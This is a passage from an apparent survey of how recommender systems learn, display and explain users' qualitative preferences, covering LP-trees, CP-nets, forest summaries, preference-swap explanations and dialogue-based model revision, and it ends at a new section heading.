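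Exact learning usually had a smaller advantage on data that was not generated from a list. Liu and Truszczynski gave a greedy and an exact learner 250 comparisons from each of their twelve converted classification datasets. The exact learner, which used a general-purpose logic solver, was more accurate by less than two percentage points on nine datasets and tied on one. Its lead was larger on the other two, radar signals (87.0% against 79.6%) and mushrooms (84.8% against 70.3%). The solver could exceed a two-minute time limit even with 250 comparisons, whereas Moussa's program took under a minute on problems with ten attributes, ten values per attribute and up to 10,000 comparisons.

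A designer working with at most about twenty attributes therefore has little reason to use the greedy algorithm for a UIUP list. But exact learning does not fill the gaps in the buyer's model. All 24 rankings score six out of six, so an exact learner has no more basis for choosing among them than a greedy one.

### Single trees against forests

Liu and Truszczynski also measured how much accuracy a forest adds. Each forest had 5,000 UIUP trees, each learned from 50 comparisons drawn at random from the training data. Such small samples make exact learning practical for each tree. The table shows held-out accuracy for four of the twelve datasets.

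| Dataset | One greedy tree | 5,000 greedy trees | 5,000 exact trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 85.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| German credit | 74.3% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Radar signals | 87.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |
| Mushrooms | 71.6% | 78.8% | 90.2% |

Greedy forests beat single greedy trees on eleven of the twelve datasets, but the median gain was about one percentage point. Forests of exact trees had a median gain of about three points. Forests of 2,000 trees did almost as well as those of 5,000. In *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (2019), Liu and Truszczynski add that the choice of voting rule has no major effect on the combined ranking.

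For a system that shows its model to the user, a gain of one to three points in accuracy seems too small to justify replacing one readable list with thousands of trees. The mushroom data are an exception, with a gain of almost 19 points from exact trees. A designer could learn both a single tree and a forest, and show the single tree only if the forest is not much more accurate.

Conditional trees present a similar trade-off between size and accuracy. On the car data, the greedy algorithm's CICP trees averaged about 110 nodes, against six for the UIUP list, but were only 0.2 points more accurate (86.0% against 85.8%). On the mushroom data, the CICP trees were five points more accurate than the list, with about 16 nodes against eight. So it makes sense to learn the simple list first and accept a larger tree only when it clearly predicts better.

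### Results on people's choices

Market researchers have tested similar learners on real consumers. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) used dynamic programming over sets twelve years before Moussa and Liu did. Its lists rank single features, such as "BlackBerry" or "Microsoft operating system", rather than whole attributes. In the main study, 339 people judged smartphones described by 16 such features. For most respondents, the lexicographic rules predicted held-out answers at least as well as models that add up weighted scores.

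Another online comparison had the opposite result. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* reports that a lexicographic model learned with a similar algorithm predicted held-out answers less accurately overall than standard conjoint analysis, the usual market-research method for estimating additive utilities. The lexicographic model did better on rankings than on ratings.

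The weakness of greedy learning also shows up with human data. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) estimates a score for each feature from a person's choices, adds random noise to the scores, and sorts the features by the noisy scores. The method repeats this many times and keeps the order that best fits the choices. It fitted and predicted choices between tablet computers substantially better than a greedy algorithm, a local search and a standard statistical model of choice.

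These studies provide clearer evidence for better learning algorithms than for lexicographic models themselves. None of them tested what happens when respondents see and correct their own model.

### Learning from past purchases

A new user may not have made any comparisons yet, but a company usually has sales records. These show what customers bought but not what they rejected. *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples* (Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin, 2018) assumes that customers are more likely to buy configurations that they rank higher. Its algorithm looks for a tree that ranks the sold configurations as high as possible on average.

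Their worked example has 45 sales, which could be the following cars.

| | Honda | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 10 | 9 |
| Minivan | 8 | 7 |
| Sport | 6 | 5 |

The algorithm ranks the values of each attribute by number of sales. For body type, the order is sedan (19), minivan (15) and sport (11), and for make it is Honda (24) and Ford (21). To determine which attribute matters more, the algorithm compares sales of the cars that have the most popular value of only one attribute. Nine customers bought the Ford sedan, which has the most popular body type but not the most popular make. The Honda minivan and the Honda sports car, which have the most popular make but not the most popular body type, sold an average of seven each. The algorithm therefore puts body type at the root.

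For a UIUP list over two-valued attributes, the algorithm simply prefers the more common value of each attribute and ranks the attributes by how common that value is. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) prove in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* that a program can also find the best list in polynomial time when attributes have more than two values. Learning a list from purchases is thus easier than learning it from comparisons, which is NP-hard. They also prove that the number of purchases needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes.

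Because the method is so simple, its ranking may not reflect what customers care about. If 90% of customers buy an automatic and 70% buy a Honda, the method ranks transmission above make. That could mean that customers care more about transmission, or that the dealer stocks few manual cars. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin acknowledge that advertising, unavailable products and confusion over too many options also influence sales.

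The experiment used data on 27,088 cars of one type sold by Renault, with 48 mostly two-valued attributes. For each car in the test data, the program simulated a customer filling in the attributes in random order and recommended a value at every step. The recommendation matched the customer's actual value 78.2% of the time with a single tree and one attribute per node, and 88.0% of the time with the sales divided into three clusters, a tree for each cluster, and up to three attributes per node. The results do not include a comparison with always recommending each attribute's most common value, which might also do well when most attributes have only two values.

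The better version was also much smaller, with about 90 nodes instead of 2,300, but its nodes can rank combinations of three attributes. A customer could not check either version at a glance. Each tree also describes a group of past buyers, so it can serve as a starting point for a new user but does not describe that person's preferences.

### Building a CP-net by asking questions

Ordinary comparisons are a poor source for learning a CP-net, because its entries hold only when other things are equal. Of the buyer's six choices, only comparison 1 is between cars that differ in a single attribute. It shows that the buyer prefers a minivan to a sedan when both are medium-priced automatic Hondas.

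*An Interactive System for Capturing Users' Qualitative Preferences in Recommender Systems* (Dave and Mouhoub, 2022) describes a system that asks the user directly for the missing comparisons. In its example, the user chooses an outfit and selects the items and colours to consider. The system then shows pairs of outfits that differ in only one item, such as a blue and a white top with the same trousers and shoes. It uses the answers to build a graph of which outfit the user prefers in each pair, extracts conditional statements such as "with a blue top, navy trousers over khaki", and draws the CP-net for the user.

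Asking about every such pair avoids the kind of gap found in the six-comparison model, because the user's answers cover every entry in the tables. But n two-valued attributes require n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ questions, one per pair, which is 12 for three attributes and 5,120 for ten. The 36 cars would require 108, and the resulting CP-net could still leave trade-offs between attributes undecided. Dave and Mouhoub suggest letting users state constraints first, so that the system can skip pairs that violate them. They report no user study, so it is unclear how many of these questions people would be willing to answer.

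## Drawing the model for the user

A learned LP-tree can be too large to take in at once. ILPref, the prototype in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, draws only the top few levels, and the user clicks on a node to expand or collapse the part of the tree below it. Each node shows an attribute and the order of its values.

Moussa built several formats for the same models. One is a collapsible list. Another, which the thesis calls a graph, shows the attributes as large circles in order of importance, with tables for the value orders and their conditions. A third is an interactive tree with labelled branches, "greater than" signs between the values, and colours that mark the path down from the root. The system can also export a model as JSON or XML for programs to read. According to Moussa, the graph made UIUP and UICP models easier to understand, but the thesis reports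 no test of this.

ILPref hides the deeper levels because the attributes there matter less, which is true over all possible pairs of cars. In a list with the order body type, make, price, transmission, the top two attributes decide 540 of the 630 pairs. But a buyer who has settled on a sedan faces only the 66 pairs of sedans. The make decides 36 of these, and the two hidden attributes decide the other 30. The display is therefore least complete for the choices a buyer makes last. Opening the relevant branch automatically once the buyer has picked a body type would help.

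### Order down the tree and across it

In an LP-tree, the attributes run from most to least important down the page, and the values run from best to worst across it. Moussa notes that both orders distinguish LP-trees from other trees.

Readers who know ordinary decision trees could easily miss that the order of branches across the page matters in an LP-tree. In a tree that sorts animals into birds and mammals, swapping two branches along with everything below them changes only how the drawing looks. But swapping the minivan and sedan branches of an LP-tree reverses the buyer's preference in 144 of the 630 pairs of cars.

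The vertical order is easier to notice but also easy to misread. In an LP-tree, nothing lower down can make up for the wrong body type if body type is at the top. A buyer may instead read the top position as a large weight and expect a very good price to make up for the wrong body type.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked people to compare a classification tree that had a systematic left-to-right layout with the same tree in a random layout. Almost half found the two equally comprehensible, 42% preferred the systematic layout and fewer than 10% preferred the random one. This suggests that many readers pay little attention to the order of branches. However, the order had no meaning in these trees, so the result does not show whether people would notice a meaningful order.

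A plain list avoids the problem of branches, but its lines still depend on their order, because the second line applies only when the first ends in a tie. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a test in which students used five kinds of rule-based models to make predictions. They were least accurate with the kind whose rules formed an ordered chain of "else-if" statements, and the paper suggests the order was the cause. The models also differed in content, so this is weak evidence.

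Moussa's "greater than" signs are an easy fix because they show the value order regardless of the position of the branches. A designer could also number the levels and write "preferred" above the leftmost branch.

### How well people read trees, tables and rules

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately people read LP-trees. The closest evidence comes from models that sort cases into categories.

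Piltaver and colleagues gave 69 people, mostly students and data-mining researchers, questions about small classification trees with 3 to 11 leaves. All of them answered the questions about classifying an example, and 52 also completed the other tasks.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain a classification | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
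| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover something unusual in the tree | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The last task is probably closest to what ILPref's users have to do. A buyer looking for a wrong inference has no specific statement to check and has to notice that something is odd. On that task, data-mining experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and students only 64%, although the students had taken at least an introductory course in the subject. Car buyers with no such training might do worse, but they would be reading about their own preferences, which should make errors easier to spot.

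How deep a person had to read in the tree affected speed and perceived difficulty more than the number of leaves did. This supports showing a few levels at first, as ILPref does, provided the user's question concerns those levels. The respondents also rated pairs of drawings on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that the second was much easier to understand. On average, they favored a graphical tree over a plain-text version by 2.31, a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names over random ones by 1.54.

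Studies disagree about which format works best. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, tested business students who had no experience with any of the formats. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), decision tables did better than trees and rules on accuracy, speed and confidence in credit-scoring problems. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one study in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with hierarchical tables, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both trees and tables for identifying specific conditions. *RuleMatrix* (2018) concludes that there is no consensus that trees are the best way to draw rule-based models.

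The best format probably depends on what the user wants to know. A table is the obvious choice for looking up whether a buyer prefers a manual transmission in a sports car, while a tree makes it easier to see which attribute overrides which. Moussa's graph for UICP models combines the two by placing tables beside an ordered chain of attributes.

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, found that some visual design choices strongly affected how quickly people processed rules but had little effect on accuracy. The advantage of readable models over opaque ones is clearer. In a small study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants rated a tree and a decision list as more usable and interpretable than a neural network, and worked through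 five prompts faster with them. None of these experiments tested how well people read the weights of an additive utility.

### Reducing a forest to a few trees

Nobody can read a forest of 5,000 trees, so ILPref shows a few representative ones. To choose them, it measures how much two trees differ using Kendall's tau distance, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders.

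Suppose cars have only two attributes, body type (sedan or minivan) and make (Honda or Ford). This gives four cars and six pairs. Here are three possible lists.

| List | Order of attributes and values | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | body type (sedan > minivan), make (Honda > Ford) | Honda sedan, Ford sedan, Honda minivan, Ford minivan |
| B | make (Honda > Ford), body type (sedan > minivan) | Honda sedan, Honda minivan, Ford sedan, Ford minivan |
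| C | body type (minivan > sedan), make (Honda > Ford) | Honda minivan, Ford minivan, Honda sedan, Ford sedan |

Tau measures how much the models' predictions differ. A and B disagree only about the Ford sedan and the Honda minivan, so their distance is 1. A and C disagree on every pair of a sedan and a minivan, so their distance is 4. The distance between B and C is 3. A drawing would suggest that A is closer to C than to B, because A and C have the same attribute at the top and B does not.

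Counting pairs one by one is impractical for large domains, since twenty two-valued attributes produce about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs. *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Li and Kazimipour, 2018) avoids this by comparing the nodes of the two trees and calculating how many disagreements each pair of nodes causes. Suppose two lists for the 36 cars have the same value orders and differ only in whether body type or make comes first. They disagree on a pair of cars when one has the better body type and the other has the better make. There are 3 pairs of body types, 1 pair of makes, and 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of price and transmission for each car, so the distance is 3 × 1 × 6² = 108.

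ILPref then selects the representatives in four steps.

1. Compute the distance between every two trees. For 5,000 trees, that is about 12.5 million distances.
2. Start with each tree as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. A branching diagram, called a dendrogram, records the distance at which each merger happens.
3. Cut the diagram at a chosen distance, so that mergers above that distance do not count.
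4. Show one tree from each remaining cluster.

The ILPref paper demonstrates this with 13 UIUP trees. It gives no rule for choosing the tree within a cluster. A reasonable choice would be the tree with the smallest total distance to the others.

The second step depends on how the program measures the distance between two clusters, and the ILPref paper is inconsistent about this. It names SLINK, an algorithm for single-link clustering, which uses the distance between the two closest members. But it describes the distance as the average over all pairs of trees in the two clusters, which is average linkage, a different method.

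The choice of linkage can greatly change the display. Two attributes with two values each allow eight UIUP lists. A chain of steps, each of at most two disagreements, connects any two of these lists, so single-link clustering with a cut at distance 2 puts all eight in one cluster and shows a single representative, even though some of the lists are exact reversals of each other. Average linkage with the same cut produces four clusters, each containing two lists that have the same favourite car and differ only in which attribute comes first.

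This chaining is the usual objection to single-link clustering, but it may matter less in practice. Allen and colleagues compared linkage methods on forests learned from a car dataset, using a score that is higher for compact, well-separated clusters. With 1,000 trees, single and average linkage both scored 2.17, and complete linkage, which compares clusters by their two most distant members, scored 2.25. With 10,000 trees, single linkage scored 2.03, average linkage 1.32 and complete linkage 0.89. However, this score favours single linkage, which is designed to keep clusters far apart. The test with 10,000 trees also used 24 clusters, and a user would struggle to read 24 representative trees.

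### One summary or visible disagreement

Even a well-chosen representative tree doesn't show how many trees it stands for or how much they differ. If one cluster has 4,900 trees and another has 100, two drawings of equal size make the clusters look equally large. The display should at least print the size of each cluster beside its tree.

Another option is to show the spread directly. In *Exploration of Preference Models using Visual Analytics*, Buchmüller, Zymla and colleagues (2024) learned a separate preference model for each of ten people, who had each compared 50 pairs of written arguments. Their display places similar models close together on a circular map, which the user can rotate and divide into groups. For each group, box plots show how much importance its members give to features such as reading time or academic vocabulary, and how much the members differ. In the example, one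 person values academic language much more than the others do.

The same idea would work for one buyer's forest. A box plot could show that body type is almost always near the top, while make ranges from second place to last. The user could no longer follow a single decision from root to leaf, but would see where the trees disagree. Buchmüller and colleagues concede that the circular layout limits how many features it can show, and that models near the centre can end up in the wrong group. They did not evaluate the display with users.

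### Drawing the ranking instead of the model

A tree or a list of weights shows a model's parameters but leaves the user to work out their consequences. Other displays show them directly. *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) groups ValueCharts and LineUp among the tools that show how each attribute contributes to an item's rank. ValueCharts, which Giuseppe Carenini and John Loyd presented in 2004, gives each attribute a strip sized by its weight, with bars inside that show how well each alternative scores. LineUp uses one stacked bar for each item, and Podium also shows its learned weights as bars.

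Here is such a table in numbers, for the buyer from the earlier example whose choices follow a point system.

| Car | Body type | Make | Price | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda sedan, medium, automatic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Honda minivan, low, automatic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Ford sedan, high, manual | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the score for sedans from 4 to 8 also moves the expensive manual Ford above the minivan, with 8 points against 7. Users can easily see this side effect in the table, but not from the weights alone.

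However, the user can see only a few rows of a combinatorial domain, and the obvious choice, the top of the ranking, can be uninformative. If a lexicographic model orders cars by body type, then make, price and transmission, the six best cars all have the favourite body type and make. They differ only in price and transmission, the attributes that a two-level tree hides. A short ranking beside a collapsed tree would therefore cover all four attributes. To check the upper levels of the model through examples, the user would also need to see cars from further down the ranking.

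The most relevant user study of a visual overview is in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents an interface for teaching simulated robots through human preferences. A circular chart arranges short clips of a robot's behaviour into groups and subgroups by similarity. The user picks two groups, watches the clips, and marks the group that is closer to the desired behaviour. Coloured lines show past comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested ones.

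The chart shows behaviours, not the learned preference model. Kompatscher and colleagues deliberately left out the model's predicted scores so that users would judge for themselves. The same concern applies to displays like ILPref's. A buyer who reads a mistaken "Honda over Ford" in a drawing might start choosing Hondas to be consistent, and the next round of learning would then confirm the error.

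Ten people took part, all with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Each used the new interface and a standard one that shows two clips at a time, and the order of the interfaces varied. They had 21 minutes with each interface, in seven rounds, and the system retrained the robot after every round. Their task was to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. If two clips were roughly tied on that, they were to prefer the one in which the robot's centre was higher. They were therefore applying a rule the researchers had given them, rather than their own preferences.

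| | Two clips at a time | Visual overview |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robots | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The widely quoted 60% improvement is the difference in the first row (60.9%). It measures how well the trained robots performed the task, not how accurately the system predicted the participants' preferences or how well the participants understood the system. With ten participants, the difference was not statistically significant, although the new interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases. FCAI's press article *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* describes the gain as "up to 60%", but 60.9% is the average, not the maximum.

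Participants also supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time. But one judgment about two groups generates preferences for several pairs of clips, so they did not necessarily make 86.7% more decisions. They rated the new interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding. Because the interface combined the overview with group comparisons, the study cannot show how much the overview contributed.

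The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 69.34%, which comes from simulated users on six tasks. That advantage was statistically significant, but the simulated users who explored the chart chose their comparisons by looking at the true rewards, which real users can only estimate. When the number of preferences was the same for both methods, the advantage was smaller and no longer significant.

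### Marking what the choices do not support

A drawing usually makes every part of the model equally prominent, whether that part is based on a hundred choices or on an arbitrary tie-break. In the six-choice example from the previous section, 24 lexicographic rankings fit all of the buyer's choices. A program can count how many of those rankings are consistent with each statement it might display.

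| Statement | Rankings that agree |
|---|---|
| Minivan over sedan over sport | 24 of 24 |
| Medium is the best price | 24 of 24 |
| Price matters more than make | 24 of 24 |
| Price matters more than transmission | 16 of 24 |
| Low price over high | 12 of 24 |
| Honda over Ford | 12 of 24 |
| Automatic over manual | 12 of 24 |

The display could draw the first three in solid lines and the rest in grey or with a question mark. It could also list make and transmission, which the greedy tree omits, under "not yet known", so that readers do not mistake their absence for indifference. The figure of 16 reflects only how many positions in the list are still open for transmission, so the display should not present it as a two-thirds probability.

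Larger models have too many possible rankings to count this way. Instead, the program could reverse one statement, learn the best model that obeys the reversed version, and see how many choices the model no longer fits. In the example, a list that puts sedans ahead of minivans can fit at most four of the six choices. A list that puts a high price ahead of a low one still fits all six, so the choices support neither order. This test requires an exact learner, since a greedy one might miss the best alternative.

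A simpler method is to print the number of choices behind each node. The trees in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues contained similar information, including small pie charts showing how a node's training examples divided between categories. Most respondents preferred the version with pie charts and colours, but four preferred a plainer one, so it may be best to let users switch such details off.

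A measure of overall fit is also useful, but it cannot replace marks on individual parts of the model. *TRIVEA* (Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) shows users how well a learned ranking matches the published one, so that they know when to rely on its explanations. This matters because, on the paper's university data, the precision of six learning algorithms among the top ten ranged from 0.07 to 0.98. But in the six-choice example, the fit is perfect even though the order of low and high price is arbitrary.

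Kompatscher and colleagues mark uncertainty in a way that shows what to ask the user next. Their system trains three neural networks from different starting points, and the grey lines connect the behaviours on which the networks' predictions disagree most. An LP-tree display could similarly mark where the rankings that still fit disagree. If the buyer clicked the question mark between low and high price, the program could show two minivans that differ only in price and ask which they would take.

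## Explaining the model one comparison at a time

Even a well-drawn model takes time to read, and a car buyer may only want to know why the system ranks one car above another. With an LP-tree, one sentence is enough, because the first attribute on which the two cars differ determines their ranking: "You put body type first and prefer minivans to sports cars." The explanation is longer for an additive utility, because every attribute on which the cars differ affects the result.

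The earlier buyer's point system gives a low-priced automatic Honda minivan 7 points and a high-priced manual Ford sedan 4. To explain this result, the system could display both sums or name the smallest change to the sedan that would reverse it. That change takes two improvements, such as a low price and an automatic transmission, which would bring the sedan to 8 points. In the conference lecture *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, Ouerdane (2026) covers both options but favours a third, which breaks the comparison into small statements of preference that the user can accept or dispute without seeing any points. Ouerdane argues that this is closer to how people reason, since they weigh options against each other directly instead of computing a total for each.

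### What the user's statements imply

As with lexicographic rankings, many sets of points can fit the same few answers. A common method called UTA picks one of them, a choice as arbitrary as the greedy learner's tie-breaks. *Robust multiple criteria ranking using a set of additive value functions* describes a more cautious method that keeps all the additive utilities that fit and finds the preferences they share. An alternative x is *necessarily preferred* to y if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every additive utility u that is consistent with the user's statements. The method requires specifying in advance which values of each attribute are better, for example that a low price is better than a high one.

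Suppose hotels differ in four ways: central or outlying, quiet or noisy, with or without breakfast, and with or without a pool. A traveller says a central location matters more than quiet, and breakfast more than a pool. The first statement means the traveller would choose a noisy central hotel over a quiet outlying one if the two hotels were otherwise the same. Here are two of the many sets of points that fit both statements.

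| Possible points | Central and breakfast against quiet and pool | Central and pool against quiet and breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| central 5, quiet 4, breakfast 3, pool 1 | 8 to 5 | 6 to 7 |
| central 5, quiet 1, breakfast 3, pool 2 | 8 to 3 | 7 to 4 |

The central hotel with breakfast beats the quiet one with a pool under every set of points that fits, including these, so the preference is necessary. The comparison in the last column is still unresolved, so the system should not present an answer to it as known.

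To test a pair, the software adds the opposite preference to the user's statements and checks whether any points still fit. If none do, the original preference is necessary. This check is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

The four attributes allow 16 hotels, which form 120 pairs. In 65 pairs, one hotel is at least as good as the other on every attribute, so the system can rank them without any statements from the traveller. The traveller's two statements let it rank another 19 pairs, leaving 36 unranked.

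### Preference swaps

A necessary preference is certain, but the reason for it can be hard to see. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2017) explain such a preference with a chain of alternatives in which each step changes only two attributes. The chain for the hotel comparison has two steps.

1. Start with the central, noisy hotel that has breakfast and no pool. Exchange the central location for quiet. The traveller likes the new hotel less, because a central location matters more than quiet.
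2. Exchange breakfast for a pool. The traveller likes this hotel less again, because breakfast matters more than a pool.

The result is the quiet, outlying hotel with a pool and no breakfast. Each step made the hotel worse for this traveller, so the first hotel is better for them than the last, even if the hotel in the middle doesn't exist.

The technique adapts an older one called even swaps, in which a person states exact trade-offs, such as how much extra rent would offset the benefit of a commute ten minutes shorter. People find such questions difficult. A preference swap only has to make the alternative worse, so the system can build the chain from what the user has already said.

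Swaps also work with numerical attributes. In an example by Belahcene and colleagues, a client chooses between two offices.

| | Commute | Gym | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended office | 45 min | no | 450 m² | €5,000 |
| Other office | 15 min | yes | 180 m² | €12,500 |

The client has only compared imaginary offices with commutes of 15 or 50 minutes and sizes of 200 or 400 m². To apply those answers, the method rounds the real offices' values to these levels, in the direction that weakens the case for its recommendation. It treats the recommended office as 50 minutes away and 400 m², and the other one as 200 m². The chain then exchanges the low cost for the short commute, and the large size for the gym.

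When each attribute has two levels, the program finds a chain by pairing every drawback of the recommended alternative with an advantage that outweighs it. If all the user's statements were about exchanging one attribute for another, every necessary preference has such a chain. With broader statements, some necessary preferences have no chain. For example, the client's answers also imply that a short commute, a gym and a large office together outweigh a low cost, but not that any one of the three does so alone, so no chain of swaps can explain the conclusion.

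### How long the chain gets

With two levels per attribute, chains stay short because each swap uses up one advantage and one drawback. Belahcene and colleagues prove that a chain for n attributes needs at most ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 alternatives, including the two that the user asked about, so twenty attributes need at most 12.

With more levels, there is no limit on the length of an explanation, even for three attributes. The proof uses a case in which the rejected alternative is 2p units better on one attribute and p units worse on each of the other two, and the user's statements support only exchanges of one unit at a time. Suppose a traveller would reject a hotel that is €20 cheaper but ten minutes further out and ten square metres smaller. In the worst case, the explanation would take 20 swaps, each of one euro for one minute or one square metre, and a finer scale would require even more.

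A chain of 20 steps can be a valid proof and still fail as an explanation, because few people would check it to the end. Errors also accumulate. If a traveller had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each step, all the judgments would be right about 90% of the time for two steps, but only 36% for twenty. Designers can shorten the chains by asking about only two reference levels per attribute. This requires more rounding, and since rounding always makes the conclusion harder to prove, the system can settle fewer comparisons.

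### Larger exchanges

A chain of swaps also cannot explain the car buyer's preference for the Honda minivan. The sedan's body type is worth 3 points more than the minivan's, while the Honda make, the low price and the automatic transmission are worth only 2 each. But make and price together outweigh body type, and a buyer can easily judge whether that is true.

Ouerdane's lecture therefore allows steps in which one advantage outweighs several drawbacks, or several advantages outweigh one drawback. It applies them to models whose weights are fully known. In one example, the higher-ranked of two medical students has better marks in biology (a weighted difference of 126), forensic pathology (40) and genetics (36), but worse marks in chemistry (70), diagnosis (60) and epidemiology (54). Biology outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology together (126 to 114), and forensic pathology and genetics together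 outweigh chemistry (76 to 70).

Finding such explanations is NP-complete, whereas finding a chain of swaps is easy, but an integer program took only a fraction of a second on synthetic problems. The larger steps explained more than 90% of the comparisons in those problems and more than 99% in a medical test, where the additive model predicted whether tumour samples were benign.

A comparison can remain unexplained even when it is not close. In *Explication de recommandations issues d'un modèle additif*, Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues (2023) justify a recommendation with a tree of comparisons that starts from the best option, and the user can question any of them. In their example, one option wins by 167 points to 129 on the features that differ. Its two advantages are worth 126 and 41, and its two drawbacks 77 and 52. The larger advantage is worth slightly less than both drawbacks together,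 and the smaller one outweighs neither, so no explanation of this kind exists. Elsewhere in the same tree, an option wins by only 129 to 128, and a single step explains it. A simple explanation is therefore not a reliable sign of a strong preference.

### Steps that the user has to confirm

Every step in the explanations so far has followed from what the user said. In *Des explications transitives questionnables au service de l’élicitation de préférences additives*, Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues (2023) also allow steps that don't. They call explanations with such steps "questionable" and use them to learn more about the user.

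Ouerdane illustrates the idea with a different traveller, who has made four choices between hotels labelled A to I. The table leaves out the features that both hotels in a choice share.

| Choice | What the choice shows |
|---|---|
| G over F | wifi over a low tourist tax |
| E over F | breakfast and wifi over a pool and a sports hall |
| H over I | a low tax and a pool over being near the city and a sports hall |
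| G over H | being near the city and a sports hall over a low tax and breakfast |

The last two rows together put a low tax and a pool above a low tax and breakfast, so this traveller prefers a pool to breakfast. The second row then implies that wifi matters at least as much as a sports hall. Replacing the sports hall with wifi in the last row shows that being near the city and having wifi outweigh a low tax and breakfast. These are the only differences between hotels G and A, so G is necessarily preferred to A.

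That argument is hard to follow. A chain of two swaps would be simpler: wifi over a low tax, and being near the city over breakfast. The traveller's choices establish the first swap but are consistent with either answer on the second. The system can still present the chain and ask whether the traveller agrees.

If the traveller refuses the second swap, the system records that breakfast matters at least as much as being near the city. It still ranks G above A, because the four choices already imply that ranking. The refusal shows that the explanation did not match the traveller's reasons, and it can change other recommendations.

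Amoussou and colleagues turn this into a procedure.

1. Choose a necessary preference between two of the available alternatives.
2. Compute the shortest explanation that contains at least one swap the user's statements do not settle.
3. Ask the user to accept or refuse its swaps.
4. Add each accepted swap to the user's statements, and each refused swap in reverse.
5. Repeat until one recommendation remains, the user has answered enough questions, or no such explanation exists.

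The worked example has eight alternatives with six two-level attributes, and the user starts with four comparisons. At that point, five alternatives could still be the best. Over the next four rounds, the user accepts six swaps and refuses two, and the number of candidates falls to four, two, two and then one.

The example also shows that explaining is not always the fastest way to learn. After the second round, the two remaining candidates differ only in that one has feature a and the other has e. A direct question about a and e would have settled the choice. The procedure instead took three questions over two more rounds, and only the last compared a with e. Amoussou and colleagues leave open how to choose which preference to explain, and that choice could make a large difference.

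The procedure also assumes the user never makes a mistake. Every answer becomes a hard constraint, so one careless refusal could permanently rule out the best alternative. The user cannot reply "I'm not sure". A later paper, *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model*, gives a faster way to compute the explanations and tests it in numerical experiments.

### Objections that change the type of model

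When a user refuses a swap, the system's information about the points changes, but the model remains additive. In *A Dialogue Game for Recommendation with Adaptive Preference Models* (Labreuche, Maudet and colleagues, 2015), an objection can also change the type of model. The system and the user take turns under fixed rules. The system can assert a ranking, ask a question or give a reason, and the user can accept, contradict, ask why or give their own reason.

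In their example, a user ranks four bikes, A to D, for a city's bike-sharing scheme. The system knows how the bikes compare on price, weight, looks, gears and dimensions. It begins with simple majority, which ranks one bike above another if it is better on more attributes. It recommends B over A, and when the user asks why, it replies that B is better on looks, gears and dimensions. The user still prefers A, because price and weight are very important.

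Simple majority treats all attributes alike, so it cannot represent this reason. The system switches to weighted majority, in which price and weight count double. That puts A above B, but it also moves D from last place to first, because D is best on both price and weight. When the system asks whether D is better than A, the user says no, because D is bad on the other three attributes. To take the size of differences into account, the system then switches to a weighted sum.

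| What the user has said | Model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How the bikes compare on each attribute | Simple majority | B, A, C, D |
| Price and weight are very important | Weighted majority | D, A, B, C |
| D is bad on looks, gears and dimensions | Weighted sum | A, B, C, D |

The weighted sum counts an advantage over a bike that is "bad" on an attribute three times as much as an ordinary advantage. The final scores are 18, 16, 14 and 12. The user accepts the ranking, and the dialogue ends after 17 turns.

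The system always uses the simplest model that can represent everything the user has said. Labreuche and colleagues prove that the dialogue always ends, and that it ends with the user's own ranking if the user's preferences fit one of the available models and the user follows certain consistency rules. If the dialogue fails with a user who follows these rules, the user's preferences fit none of the models.

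This would address the problem of choosing a model family before learning anything about the user. Labreuche and colleagues note that their approach could include other properties of preferences, such as the conditional ones that CP-nets represent. But the choice of model depends on the user's words. Someone who calls price "very important" may only be defending one choice, yet the system would apply the remark to every comparison. The system did this with the first correction in the example, and the ranking recovered only because the system happened to ask about D. Four bikes give only six pairs to discuss, but in a combinatorial domain such a side effect could go unnoticed. The proofs also assume that users do not change their minds during the dialogue.

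### Evidence from people

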